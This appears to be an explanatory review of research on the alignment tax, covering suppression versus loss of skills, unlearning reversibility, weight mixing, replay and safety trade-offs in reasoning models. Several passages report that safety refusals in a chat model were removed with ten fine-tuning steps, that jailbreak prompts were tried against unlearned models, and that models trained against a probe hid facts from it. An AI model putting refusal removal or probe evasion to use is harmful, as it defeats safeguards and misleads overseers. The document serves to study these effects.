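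Two further tests support the explanation. In one, the researchers changed the training objective so that it stopped pushing down any token already about 3,000 times less likely than the most likely one. The use of deleted expansions then levelled off at a small value, but q fell exactly as before, so continued suppression can't be the cause of the damage to the representations. In the other, they added a constant pull on the weights, either towards their pretrained values, which delayed or prevented the representations' decay, or towards zero (weight decay, a common setting), which could make it start sooner. Neither pull changed the initial suppression.

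#### English and French

To see whether ordinary language behaves the same way, the researchers trained a model with 34 million weights on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, it had stopped writing French.

To test the representations, they compared the model's activations for a French sentence with those for the same words shuffled. If the two become alike, the activations no longer reflect what makes the sentence coherent. The activations became alike only after step 100. Results were similar when they fine-tuned on French alone and when they replaced French with Turkish.

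The researchers then trained copies of the English-only model on bilingual text again. A copy from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Copies from step 1,000 onwards needed nearly as much training as the control, a model that had only ever seen English, so savings were close to zero. The control learned French faster than a network with random weights, so a tester who used a random network as the control would still have reported savings.

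Luo and colleagues conclude that the separation is a general feature of fine-tuning on natural language, which is more than their evidence supports. The bilingual experiments had one fine-tuning run per language. When they fine-tuned coding models with up to 1.5 billion weights on a single code format, they saw the separation only in some cases. Recovery also stayed easy for very different lengths of time. In the grammar it stayed easy for orders of magnitude more steps than suppression took, but in the bilingual model decay began within a few hundred steps.

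#### When relearning is slower than learning

For the grammar, the researchers retrained copies of the fine-tuned model on all the rules. At each level, they counted the steps until deleted expansions made up 45% of the expansions the model wrote, compared with 50% in the full grammar. As a control, they trained a network starting from random weights.

Copies taken after the suppression but before the decay relearned the three upper levels faster than the control learned them, and their advantage was larger at higher levels. On the lowest level, relearning took longer than learning from nothing, whatever the starting point.

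The lowest level consists of the token pairs that the grammar allows, which a random network learns within very few steps. The fine-tuned model first has to undo the suppression by raising probabilities that training pushed far down. If the control needed 50 steps and the fine-tuned model 200 (again invented numbers), savings would be 1 − 200/50, or −300%. Yet the probes for this level showed that the model still represented the deleted rules intact, so negative savings would not prove that the knowledge was gone.

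A random network may also be the wrong control here, although earlier it looked too generous. It starts by giving every pair of tokens about the same probability, so it has no suppression to undo. A model trained from scratch on only the kept rules would, like the fine-tuned model, have learned to give the deleted rules almost no probability. Comparing the two would therefore isolate what the earlier training had left behind. Luo and colleagues used this kind of control for French but not for the grammar.

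Suppression also slowed relearning at the upper levels, where relearning time began to rise while the representations were still intact. This happened because further fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less likely. Once the representations had decayed, only the top level could still be relearned faster than from random weights. The number of steps needed to restore a skill therefore depends on both how far training has suppressed its outputs and how much of the underlying structure remains. This part of the experiment used a single seed, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

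### Collapse, recovery and erosion

In the grammar experiments, suppressed behaviour stayed suppressed as long as fine-tuning continued. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found a case where such behaviour returned by itself.

They used invented biographies, as Zheng and colleagues had, but split the possible answers for each attribute, such as a hometown, into two halves. People in group A had answers from one half and people in group B from the other. They trained a transformer on both groups together, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

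The model's recall of the facts about A collapsed well before it had learned the new facts. As it learned them, its recall of A partly recovered, although no fact about A appeared in the fine-tuning data. Recall then declined again, slowly and permanently. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall did not collapse, and the model slowly forgot both groups.

#### A shift that hides every old fact at once

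The quickest way for the model to reduce its errors on the new people in B is to make all of B's answers more likely. Hometown questions are worded the same for everyone, so this change also affects questions about people in A. The model then names one of B's cities for people in A, even if it still ranks the right city first among A's cities.

Palit and colleagues checked this by splitting the change in the model's output scores for each old fact:

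change for one fact = average change for all such facts + remainder

Subtracting the average change eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. The average change therefore hides the old facts, while the rest of the change, which differs from fact to fact, erodes them.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales the activations to a fixed size. As the shared part of the activations grows, normalisation shrinks the part that distinguishes one person from another. At first this helps the model with the new people, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned those people individually, the shared part interferes, and training reduces it. The facts about A then become readable again. In a simplified version of the model without normalisation, the collapse was permanent.

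The experiment also shows again that step count is a poor measure of training progress. Changing the learning rate and batch size changed the number of steps to the low point by a factor of three, but the low point always came at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts. That accuracy was the better measure of progress, at least for a fixed number of new facts. Higher learning rates also made the collapse deeper. Zhou notes that other researchers have seen a sharp drop followed by a partial recovery when language models continue pretraining, which they call a stability gap.

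#### A pretrained language model

The researchers repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, using facts it already knew. They fine-tuned it on new facts about either invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, or real products whose manufacturers it didn't know.

Recall of the old facts dropped in both cases but recovered only with the invented people. A product's name hints at what kind of company makes it, so the shared shift stays useful and training never reverses it. An invented person's name gives no such hint. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of fact also differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

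Researchers could restore most of the old facts even in the case where further training never did. For each weight matrix, they took the total change since the start of fine-tuning and removed its single strongest direction. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit needs no gradient steps, but it needs the original weights, and anyone who has those could go back to them. Unlike going back, the edit kept part of the new learning. Once the new facts were partly learned, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on the new ones.

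#### The date of the test

Suppose the scores on a set of old facts went like this during fine-tuning:

| Steps of fine-tuning | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default score on the old facts | 95% | 20% | 75% | 55% |

A developer who tested at step 100 would report a loss of 75 points, while one who tested at step 1,000 would report a loss of 20. With a target of 70%, the score on the old facts is below target at step 100, above it at step 1,000 and below it again at step 10,000.

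Whether the old facts count as lost or suppressed at step 100 also depends on which training steps the budget allows. If 900 further steps on the new facts count as elicitation, the old facts are suppressed, because those steps raise the score on them to 75% without any old examples. If only steps on old facts count, the question stays open until someone runs that experiment. At step 10,000, more training on the new facts would lower the score on the old ones further.

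Whether a skill counts as suppressed or lost can depend on when the model is tested, even if its default score stays the same. The bilingual model wrote no French at step 100 or at step 1,000. A small budget of training steps on bilingual text restored its French at step 100 but not at step 1,000, so the skill counted as suppressed at first and lost later. A finished aligned model is in effect tested at the point where alignment training stopped, which developers choose for other reasons. Testing a few copies saved before that point would show whether the skill was declining or recovering.

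### Reversible and irreversible loss

Research on unlearning provides the harshest cases, because its methods set out to destroy what the model knows. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify the results by comparing scores at three moments:

drop after unlearning = original score − score after unlearning

drop after retraining = original score − score after retraining

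Forgetting is reversible if the drop in performance after retraining is close to zero, and irreversible if it stays large. It is catastrophic if the model also does much worse on material it was supposed to keep. The retraining can use no more examples than the unlearning did, so "irreversible" here means not recovered with that many examples. Xu and colleagues give no exact thresholds and say that setting them would be hard.

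In their main experiments, a model called Yi-6B received up to 100 requests in turn to forget sets of scientific abstracts and computer code. The simplest method, gradient ascent, changes the weights so as to increase the model's error on the text. The researchers then retrained the model on the same text. They also tracked its score on GSM8K, the test of school maths, which nobody was trying to remove. These are the results after 100 requests:

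| Learning rate | Forgotten text: after unlearning | Forgotten text: after retraining | School maths: after unlearning | School maths: after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 12.3% | 39.9% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 39.9% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The original model scored 78.9% on the text it was later made to forget and 39.6% on school maths. At the middle learning rate, its maths score fell to zero and then fully recovered with retraining. The retraining data was abstracts and code, which are unlikely to have taught the model to solve word problems, so most of the skill must have survived. The recovery on the forgotten text is weaker evidence, because the model was retrained on the same text it was then tested on.

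Neither score came back with the highest learning rate. But the maths score after unlearning was zero at both of the higher rates, so the default score did not indicate which loss was reversible.

#### Four methods that failed

After a similar unlearning run at a learning rate of 0.000006, Xu and colleagues tried to recover the forgotten text without retraining. They put five examples of it in the prompt, reworded the inputs, added a standard jailbreak text, and stored the weights at a lower precision, which can erase the small changes that unlearning makes. The score was zero after unlearning. None of the four methods raised it above 0.03%, but retraining raised it to 78.21%.

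The model had broken down so badly that it also failed on the text it was meant to keep. A prompt can only help a model that can still process it, so after a general collapse, failed prompting is very weak evidence about which skills remain in the weights. A tester who could only use prompts would still have called this knowledge lost with some confidence, because several different methods had all failed.

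The choice of retraining data mattered as much as the amount. Retraining on a tenth of the forgotten text raised the score to 67.28%. The same amount of unrelated text left it at 0.02%, but ten times as much raised it to 65.66%. The unrelated text didn't contain the forgotten abstracts, so it must have repaired general damage that was blocking everything else. The recovery doesn't prove that the model remembered the particular abstracts, since a model that can predict ordinary scientific prose will get many of their words right.

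One unlearning method appeared to achieve the field's goal of targeted, permanent removal. It changes only the most influential weights, and it reduced accuracy on the forgotten text from 78.9% to 27.8%. Retraining on unrelated text raised accuracy only to 31.5%. Xu and colleagues call this "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to include "seemingly", because in their main experiments retraining on a tenth of the forgotten text was enough to reverse the loss.

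#### Retraining can do the damage

Gradient steps meant to restore a skill can also destroy it. After six unlearning requests at the highest learning rate, one model still scored 24.7% on school maths. Retraining on the forgotten text reduced this to 2.0%. Anyone who saw only the score after retraining would have blamed the unlearning for a loss that mostly happened during retraining.

A failed restoration is therefore ambiguous unless the tester measures the score during retraining as well as at the end. It would also help to run the same steps on the base model, because if they lower its score too, the problem is the retraining recipe.

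### Forecasting recovery before training

Retraining every saved copy of a model takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to predict the outcome from the weights. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such a prediction in *Measure, Don't Optimize* on 398 publicly available models that had unlearned facts about fictional authors.

They ask a question that points to a forgotten author without naming them. If the model doesn't produce the name, they look at the activations in its middle and later layers. A tool called the Jacobian lens estimates how the remaining layers would transform these activations and turns the result into a ranking of possible tokens. The author counts as accessible if part of the name appears among the top ten. The researchers then place the share of accessible authors on a scale:

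J-Access = (unlearned model − never-trained model) / (original model − never-trained model)

A score of 0 means the names are no more accessible than in a model trained without those authors, and 1 means they are as accessible as before unlearning. The median score was 0.69, and 73% of the models scored significantly above 0.

To see whether the score predicts recovery, Song and colleagues fine-tuned selected models, along with the never-trained model, on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They recorded the first step at which the average probability of the right answers reached half its original level, and treated runs that never reached it as censored. This target is low, but the design combines Deeb and Roger's split with a never-trained control.

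Models with higher scores before retraining recovered faster and more completely. The score could help a developer choose between two training recipes or decide which saved copies are worth retraining, but it couldn't identify which individual facts would come back. It also relies on a list of words to look for, which suits an author's name, but there is no obvious list for a procedure such as long division.

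The forecast stops working when models are trained to get a low score on it. The models trained this way recovered more of the forgotten facts than before, because the training had led them to store the facts where the test didn't measure.

Xu and colleagues propose a simpler predictor of reversibility, the average distance that a model's activations have moved from their original position. For Yi-6B, it was about 133 in the irreversible case and 10 to 12 in the two reversible ones. The measure is less reliable for comparisons across training methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent moved the activations by 2.56, and retraining brought accuracy on the forgotten text to 77.2%. Negative preference optimization (NPO), an adaptation of DPO that uses only rejected answers, moved them by only 1.26 at a higher learning rate, but accuracy recovered only to 43.6%. A threshold based on one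 method would have given the wrong prediction for the other.

### From fine-tuning and unlearning to RLHF

Almost all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning or from unlearning, and Luo and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. The closest cases are unlearning methods whose objective comes from preference training. After 100 requests with NPO at a learning rate of 0.000005, Yi-6B still scored 37.5% on school maths, so the side effects were far milder than with gradient ascent. At 0.00003 its score fell to 1.0%, and retraining didn't restore it. The learning rate therefore seems to matter for more than gradient ascent. In Song and colleagues' collection, models trained with DPO to say that they didn't know the answer had a median score of 0.59, so the names were often still accessible.

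Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had been through RLHF, also provides a direct test. Zheng and colleagues removed its refusals with ten gradient steps, restoring a behaviour that Meta's safety training had suppressed. This result concerns willingness more than ability, so it offers little evidence about a skill such as translation, which RLHF might damage by accident.

If the account of the two timescales is right, some features of RLHF should protect old skills. RLHF typically uses a low learning rate, which slows noisy drift more than suppression. It also trains the model on its own answers, so once the model stops producing some kind of answer, training no longer penalises that answer directly. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, keeps lowering the probability of everything absent from its data. Undoing the suppression might therefore take fewer steps after RLHF.

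RLHF could also make the decay worse because rewards for a handful of sampled answers give a noisier signal than complete worked answers, and noise drives the slow decay. The usual penalty on drift doesn't replace the pull that protected representations in the grammar experiments, because that pull acted on the weights, while the RLHF penalty acts on the model's output probabilities for the training prompts. The weights can still change in ways that leave those outputs the same but damage skills the prompts never exercise.

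A developer could save copies of the model during RLHF, retrain each on ordinary pretraining text with fixed settings, and measure the skills that had dropped. Repeating the whole run at half the learning rate would help separate suppression from noisy drift. A drop caused by suppression should then take about twice as many steps to appear, and one caused by noisy drift about four times as many.

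## How each criterion changes the alignment tax

A developer who has tried prompts, examples and gradient steps on an aligned model knows roughly how hard it is to bring a skill back. Those results can still give three different figures for the alignment tax:

drop in default score = base model's default score − aligned model's default score

restoration cost = smallest budget at which the aligned model reaches the target score

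equal-budget gap = base model's best score at budget b − aligned model's best score at budget b

The drop in default score is the simplest measure of the alignment tax to compute, because it only requires testing each model once, without elicitation. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a safety training method for reasoning models, defines the tax on reasoning as this drop.

In the invented example, skills X and Y both fell from 70% to 40%, so the drop is 30 points for each. Restoring them to 70% took 100 examples for X and 5,000 for Y. The equal-budget gap depends on the budget:

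| | Nothing | 10 examples in the prompt | 100 fine-tuning examples | 5,000 fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for X | 30 points | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Gap for Y | 30 points | 30 | 26 | 10 |

On a graph of the two models' elicitation curves, the gap is the vertical distance between the curves at one budget.

Suppose a tax counts as permanent if some of it remains after the developer has spent everything that the criterion allows. The verdicts are then:

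| Criterion | Tax on X | Permanent? | Tax on Y | Permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in default score | 30 points | Yes | 30 points | Yes |
| Restoration cost, limit of 100 examples | 100 examples | No | More than 100 examples | Yes |
| Restoration cost, limit of 5,000 examples | 100 examples | No | 5,000 examples | No |
| Equal-budget gap at 100 examples | 3 points | Yes, but small | 26 points | Yes |
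| Equal-budget gap at 5,000 examples | 0 points | No | 10 points | Yes |

Judged by default scores, every tax is permanent, since that criterion allows no examples for restoring the capability. With a limit of 5,000 examples, neither X's tax nor Y's is permanent by restoration cost, but a third of Y's tax remains by the equal-budget gap. The 3-point gap on X at 100 examples could be noise, since on a 200-question test the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

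### The same budget for both models

After training on 5,000 examples of Y, the aligned model is back at 70% on Y, where the base model started. But a developer could have trained the base model on the same examples and reached 80%. Alignment training therefore still leaves the developer's model 10 points lower. The 70% target doesn't reflect this gap because it is fixed at the base model's original score.

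Giving the budget only to the aligned model can make a tax look like a gain. With 100 examples, the aligned model scores 71% on X, one point above the base model's default score. But the base model scores 74% with the same examples, so alignment training has not improved X.

The opposite mistake is to give worked examples only to the base model. This is tempting because base models often need examples to identify the task. On X, it would produce an alignment tax of 32 points, compared with 10 points when both models get ten examples.

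An equal-budget gap can be negative, as with the gains in school maths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found after post-training. A developer who adds up taxes across skills must decide whether to let such gains offset losses in other skills. Under the definition in *SAVeR²*, the tax on a skill that improves is zero.

The gap measures how much capability a developer with that budget loses to alignment training, not how much the aligned model retained. Even the never-trained control trails the base model by 64 points at 100 examples but by only 25 at 5,000.

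### Whether a cheap fix makes the tax temporary

Since X takes only 100 examples to restore, it is tempting to conclude that alignment training did no lasting harm to it:

1. The aligned model reaches the target on X with 100 examples.
2. Anyone who needs X can spend that much.
3. Spending it leaves the rest of the model's behaviour as it was.
4. So the 30-point drop is a default that people can change, and not a permanent cost.

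The experiment establishes only the first premise. The second fails if the people who need X can't train the model, or if they have to restore X again each time they use it. The third fails if restoring X damages the alignment or another skill.

#### Keeping the alignment

Zheng and colleagues removed Llama-2's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, none of them openly harmful, so fine-tuning on 100 examples of X could plausibly remove them by accident. If the restored model also answers harmful requests, the developer has something like the base model.

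To rule this out, the developer has to score the skill and the alignment on the same model with the same prompt. It would be misleading to report 71% on X from the retrained model beside a refusal rate from the original one. The joint test also needs a second threshold, the lowest alignment score that the developer will accept. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model has to refuse at least 90% of harmful requests:

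| Model | Score on X | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 40% | 95% |
| After 100 examples of X | 71% | 60% |
| After 90 examples of X and 10 refusals | 70% | 94% |

X is an adjustable default if at least one setting within the budget reaches the target on X and keeps alignment above its threshold. It is a trade if some settings within the budget reach the target but every one that does pushes alignment below the threshold. A developer who tried only 100 examples of X would report a trade, but replacing ten of them with refusals shows that X is an adjustable default at the same budget.

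One setting that passes both tests is enough to establish an adjustable default. A finding that a skill is lost, or that it trades off against alignment, depends on the methods tried so far, and a better method can overturn it. The risk to alignment is therefore a good reason to run the joint test, but it doesn't show that easily restoring a capability always weakens alignment.

The alignment test should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Sometimes the developer wanted to suppress the skill itself, such as the ability to explain how to make a nerve agent. Restoring such a skill undoes the alignment by definition, and its absence should not count as a tax.

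#### Access

The equal-budget gap on X stays at 10 points for a customer who can only send prompts, so this customer's alignment tax is permanent. The company that holds the weights can remove nearly all of the tax.

The company could close this gap without any new research, by releasing a version with X restored or by letting customers fine-tune the model. So the customer's tax is partly the result of a business decision. Until the company changes that decision, the tax is temporary only for people who can train the model, and anyone who publishes a figure for the tax should specify who those people are.

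#### Paying once or at every call

Suppose that a score of 60% on X is good enough. Ten worked examples in the prompt achieve this, and so does fine-tuning. If each example is 300 tokens long, the prompt adds 3,000 tokens to every call. At a price of $1 per million tokens, that is $0.003 per call. Suppose fine-tuning costs $600, including writing and checking the examples. Then:

break-even number of calls = one-off cost / extra cost per call = 600 / 0.003 = 200,000

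Someone who makes 1,000 calls a day reaches this point after 200 days, so if a new model replaces the old one after six months, the long prompt is cheaper. Someone who makes 50,000 calls a day reaches it after four days, so fine-tuning is cheaper. Over 10 million calls, the prompt would cost $30,000.

The break-even point depends heavily on prices. If the fine-tuned model costs $0.001 more per call to run, the saving per call falls to $0.002 and break-even rises to 300,000 calls. If the fine-tuned model costs nothing extra to run but the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for text that repeats from call to call, break-even rises to 2 million calls.

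A recurring cost should not be counted like 30 missing points that no amount of money can recover, because people can avoid it by not using the skill. But it can be large, and describing restoration as taking "ten examples" leaves it out. A developer can include it by multiplying the cost per call by the number of calls the model is likely to handle before it is replaced.

#### Damage to other skills

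Fine-tuning on X could lower the score on a third skill, Z, by as much as it raises the score on X. If a developer restored five skills one at a time and tested only the one being restored, the first four might end up damaged again.

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) looks for such side effects using 28 existing benchmarks and sorts the results into three groups. CAN covers what a model can do with an ideal prompt, such as answering questions or reasoning. WILL covers what it does by default, such as how readily it answers and how much it writes. HOW covers how reliably it follows instructions, such as using the right format or remembering what it agreed to earlier in a conversation.

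The split resembles the one between the skills a model retains and its scores under default conditions. But the tests in CAN are mostly ordinary benchmarks, which Thede and colleagues ran with fixed sampling settings. A low CAN score may therefore still mean that the test failed to elicit a skill the model has, and searching for better prompts would show how often this happens.

The experiments took seven models that already followed instructions and trained them further on legal or medical material. After legal training, a Qwen model with 80 billion weights scored slightly higher on standard tests, by 0.4% on exam questions and 0.7% on instruction following, but its score for working in other languages fell by 16.4%. These are relative changes, so a 16.4% fall would take a score of 50 to 41.8. A developer who restored a skill and then checked only the two standard tests could miss a loss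 of this size.

Later training sometimes repaired earlier damage. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered the Llama models' instruction-following score by 13.5%, and DPO afterwards reduced this loss to 1.7%. But DPO used a large dataset of 126,000 examples, and the Llama and Gemma models recovered only part of their ability to stay consistent over several turns. When Thede and colleagues applied DPO directly to the original models, the Llama models' score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%. The kind of training that restores one behaviour can therefore weaken another, including a safety behaviour.

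A developer can limit the damage by training an adapter for X and loading it only when a task needs X. All other calls then use the original aligned model. This doesn't help with a task that needs X and Z together, so the developer should test both skills with the adapter loaded.

### Mixing the old weights back in

A developer who still has an earlier version of the model can undo part of the alignment training by mixing the two sets of weights:

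mixed weights = (1 − λ) × earlier weights + λ × aligned weights

The mixture is the earlier model at λ = 0 and the aligned model at λ = 1. Mixing takes no training, and the developer can try several values of λ to look for one that passes both parts of the joint test.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues compared this method with several others on OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion weights. They first taught the model to follow instructions. Then they had it write several answers to each prompt, picked the best with a reward model, trained it on that answer, and repeated. As the reward rose, scores in translation and reading comprehension fell. They measured the tax relative to the instruction-following model, so it excludes anything the model lost while learning to follow instructions.

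Stopping early, penalising changes in the weights and training only an adapter all reduced the alignment tax, but they also reduced the reward. Mixing the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-offs between tax and reward. Lin and colleagues recommend λ = 0.2, which they report reduces the tax without hurting alignment. As their formula is written, this keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made to the weights.

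Lin and colleagues also tried giving the early, middle and late layers different values of λ, with an average of 0.2. For Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO, this raised the reading score from 37.47 to 38.93 and the translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. The share of its answers that GPT-4 judged better than a reference answer rose from 8.10% to 9.32%. So the mixed model improved on both skills and on this measure of alignment, which rewards helpful answers and doesn't test safety. They acknowledge that the method doesn't eliminate the tax.

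#### A joint test on newer models

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) mixes the weights of the released base and instruction-tuned versions of several open models. Its main method follows a curved path between the two, but straight averaging gave similar results. The table shows scores for Google's Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro (exam questions with up to ten options), IFEval (checkable instructions) and ToxiGen (a toxic-language test where higher scores are safer).

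| λ | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.35 | 19.41 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.25 | 40.67 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.22 | 55.45 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.43 | 76.16 | 58.2 |
| 1 (aligned model) | 39.82 | 77.08 | 86.4 |

Alignment training lowered this model's MMLU-Pro score by 2.5 points. At λ = 0.4, the model has the highest MMLU-Pro score of any setting, but it loses most of its gain in instruction following and nearly all of its gain in safety. At λ = 0.7, it still beats the base model on MMLU-Pro but loses 22 points on IFEval and 32 on ToxiGen. If the target is the base model's MMLU-Pro score, both settings reach it by trading away instruction following and safety.

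At λ = 0.9 the mixed model recovers about 64% of the tax and loses less than a point on IFEval. A developer who cared only about instruction following might accept this as a partly adjustable default. But the safety score falls by 28 points, about two thirds of what alignment training had added, so the verdict depends on whether the developer also tests safety.

The larger Gemma-3-27B does better on the first two tests. At λ = 0.9 it scores 49.78 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 49.39 for the base model and 47.80 for the aligned one, and its IFEval score falls only from 80.59 to 77.63. If a 3-point drop in instruction following is acceptable, its lost knowledge counts as an adjustable default. Hu and colleagues ran the toxicity test only on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, so testing the 27B model could change this classification too.

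They argue that mixing adds no new danger, because no mixed model is less safe than the base model, which is already public. Their results don't quite support this. All nine Qwen mixtures scored between 1 and 2.5 points below the Qwen base model on ToxiGen, though differences this small may be noise. In any case, a company deciding whether to deploy a mixed model will compare it with the aligned model it would otherwise use, which is much safer.

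The ToxiGen score barely changes between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, which suggests that it has reached a floor and can't show smaller changes. Most of its drop from the aligned model's score happens between λ = 1 and λ = 0.9, the smallest step tested. A value such as 0.97 might keep more of the safety while recovering some of the knowledge, and it could be tested without any training.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the largest tax in these experiments, which was a loss of calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. On MMLU-Pro, alignment training increased the average gap between Gemma-3-12B's confidence and its accuracy from about 2 percentage points to 53. Gemma-3-4B's gap grew from 2 points to 64, even though its accuracy rose from 27.94% to 29.80%. The 4B model therefore has a negative tax when measured by accuracy,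 but a severe one when measured by how far a user can trust its stated confidence. Mixing helps here as well, since the 12B model's gap is 22 points at λ = 0.4 and 43 at λ = 0.9.

#### Where the restored skill comes from

None of this shows that the aligned model had kept the missing knowledge. Suppose a skill depends on a single weight and works whenever that weight is above 1. The weight is 2 in the base model, and alignment training reduces it to 0, which wipes out the skill. Mixing the two models at λ = 0.4 gives a weight of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, so the skill works again even though the aligned model contributed nothing to it.

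The base model's weights contain the whole skill, so mixing them into the aligned model uses an enormous elicitation budget. The mixing ratio is one number, but on the bit scale of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the program would also have to include the compressed difference between the two sets of weights, which is about 12 billion bits for Gemma-3-12B. A prompt of a few thousand bits that restored the same points would be far better evidence that the aligned model had kept the knowledge.

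The aligned weights probably contribute something to the mixture. At λ = 0.4, the Gemma-3-12B mixture scores 1.9 points more on MMLU-Pro than the base model, which the base weights alone can't explain. But the extra points could come from better handling of the question format. A stricter test would destroy a skill in one copy of the aligned model, leave another copy intact, and mix each separately with the base model. If the skill returned equally well in both mixtures, its return would not be evidence that the ordinary aligned model had kept it.

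Whether a capability was lost or suppressed may not matter to a developer who has the weights from before and after alignment training and only wants to recover the benchmark points, but it matters a great deal to anyone who has only the aligned model. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can mix the weights of a model available only through an API.

### Preventing the drop with replay

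Replay, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, mixes earlier training data, or similar text, into the new training. It prevents a loss of capability but doesn't reverse one, so even when developers can avoid the alignment tax in their next model, it can be permanent in the one people already use.

Lin and colleagues tested replay as an alternative to mixing weights. They added up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, about 400 million tokens. Replay beat weight mixing on reading comprehension but did worse on common-sense questions and translation. They suspect that the replayed text covered too little, since it was only about 0.03% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens and some skills may hardly have appeared in it.

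More recent work suggests that how a developer uses the old text matters as much as how much they use. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and tracked its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Llama's pretraining data isn't public, so they tried two substitutes, the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3, and text that the Llama model generated when given only the marker that begins a document. Despite its instruction tuning, the model produced text such as the opening of a medical abstract or a piece of Python code.

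When Marek and colleagues penalised changes in the model's predictions on the replay text, either substitute almost completely prevented the drop in general knowledge. When they instead trained the model to predict the OLMo text, it forgot more than with no replay. They suggest that training it to predict the text makes it learn a new kind of text, while the penalty only trains it to keep its old predictions.

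This was ordinary fine-tuning of a small model on code. In alignment training, the penalty could work against the goal, because the developer wants to change some of the old predictions. For instance, if the replay text includes insults, the penalty helps preserve the model's tendency to continue them. Replay therefore needs the joint test as much as restoration does.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

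Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and training them to do this can weaken their refusals. Developers then add safety training, which can weaken the reasoning. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) measured both effects on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from Qwen-32B-instruct.

The researchers fine-tuned the model for five passes on 1,000 safety examples, either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. Each DirectRefusal example pairs a harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while the SafeChain examples contain long chains of thought. The reasoning score is the average score on two maths tests and one graduate-level science test, and the harmful score is the share of 1,000 test prompts that the model answered harmfully.

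| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8 |

The default score drops 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. DirectRefusal made the model safer than SafeChain did but harmed its reasoning more, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable.

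But these are default scores, so they can't show whether a small elicitation budget would recover the reasoning without losing the refusals. The DirectRefusal examples all had the same short thought, which may have taught the model to stop thinking too early. If so, telling it to reason at length might bring back many of the missing points. Repeating the original reasoning training would be riskier, because the first round raised the harmful score from 16.7 to 60.4.

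The size of the tax also depends on the starting point. Compared with s1.1-32B, the SafeChain model reasons worse and is safer. Compared with Qwen-32B-instruct, it scores 15.6 points higher on reasoning and gives nearly twice as many harmful answers. Someone who used Qwen-32B-instruct as the starting point would find a negative tax on reasoning and conclude that the whole training procedure had made the model less safe.

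After SafeChain training, another reasoning model, LIMO32B, fell from 49.49% to 41.41% on the science test, while its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5. This result doesn't fit the idea that the alignment tax is a trade of capability for safety, because the model lost accuracy without becoming safer.

#### The same safety lessons in the model's own words

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that much of the damage came from the style of the examples, which people or other models had written. They had the model under training rephrase each chain of thought and answer in its own words. They kept the original text when the new version was too long or commented on the task, and then fine-tuned the model as usual.

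Before safety training, the model s1.1-7B had an average reasoning score of 57.8% and gave safe answers to 38.3% of the prompts in three safety tests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rephrased | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

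With DirectRefusal, rephrasing reduced the tax from 39.3 points to 9.1 and lowered safety by 3.2 points. With R1-ACT, it cut the tax by more than half without lowering the safety average. Most of the tax in these two cases was therefore unnecessary for safety, since rephrasing kept safety nearly the same with a much smaller tax. With STAR-1, whose original wording had done less harm, the improvement was only 3.4 points.

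The R1-ACT models are less safe than their safety average suggests. On a fourth safety test, BeaverTails, about 40% of their answers were harmful with either wording, compared with 55.1% before safety training. The reasoning scores may also understate the tax, because every model had to finish thinking and answering within 5,000 tokens. Under this limit, s1.1-7B scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro before safety training, half the score of the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If it often ran out of tokens, its starting score was too low, which made the measured drop too small.

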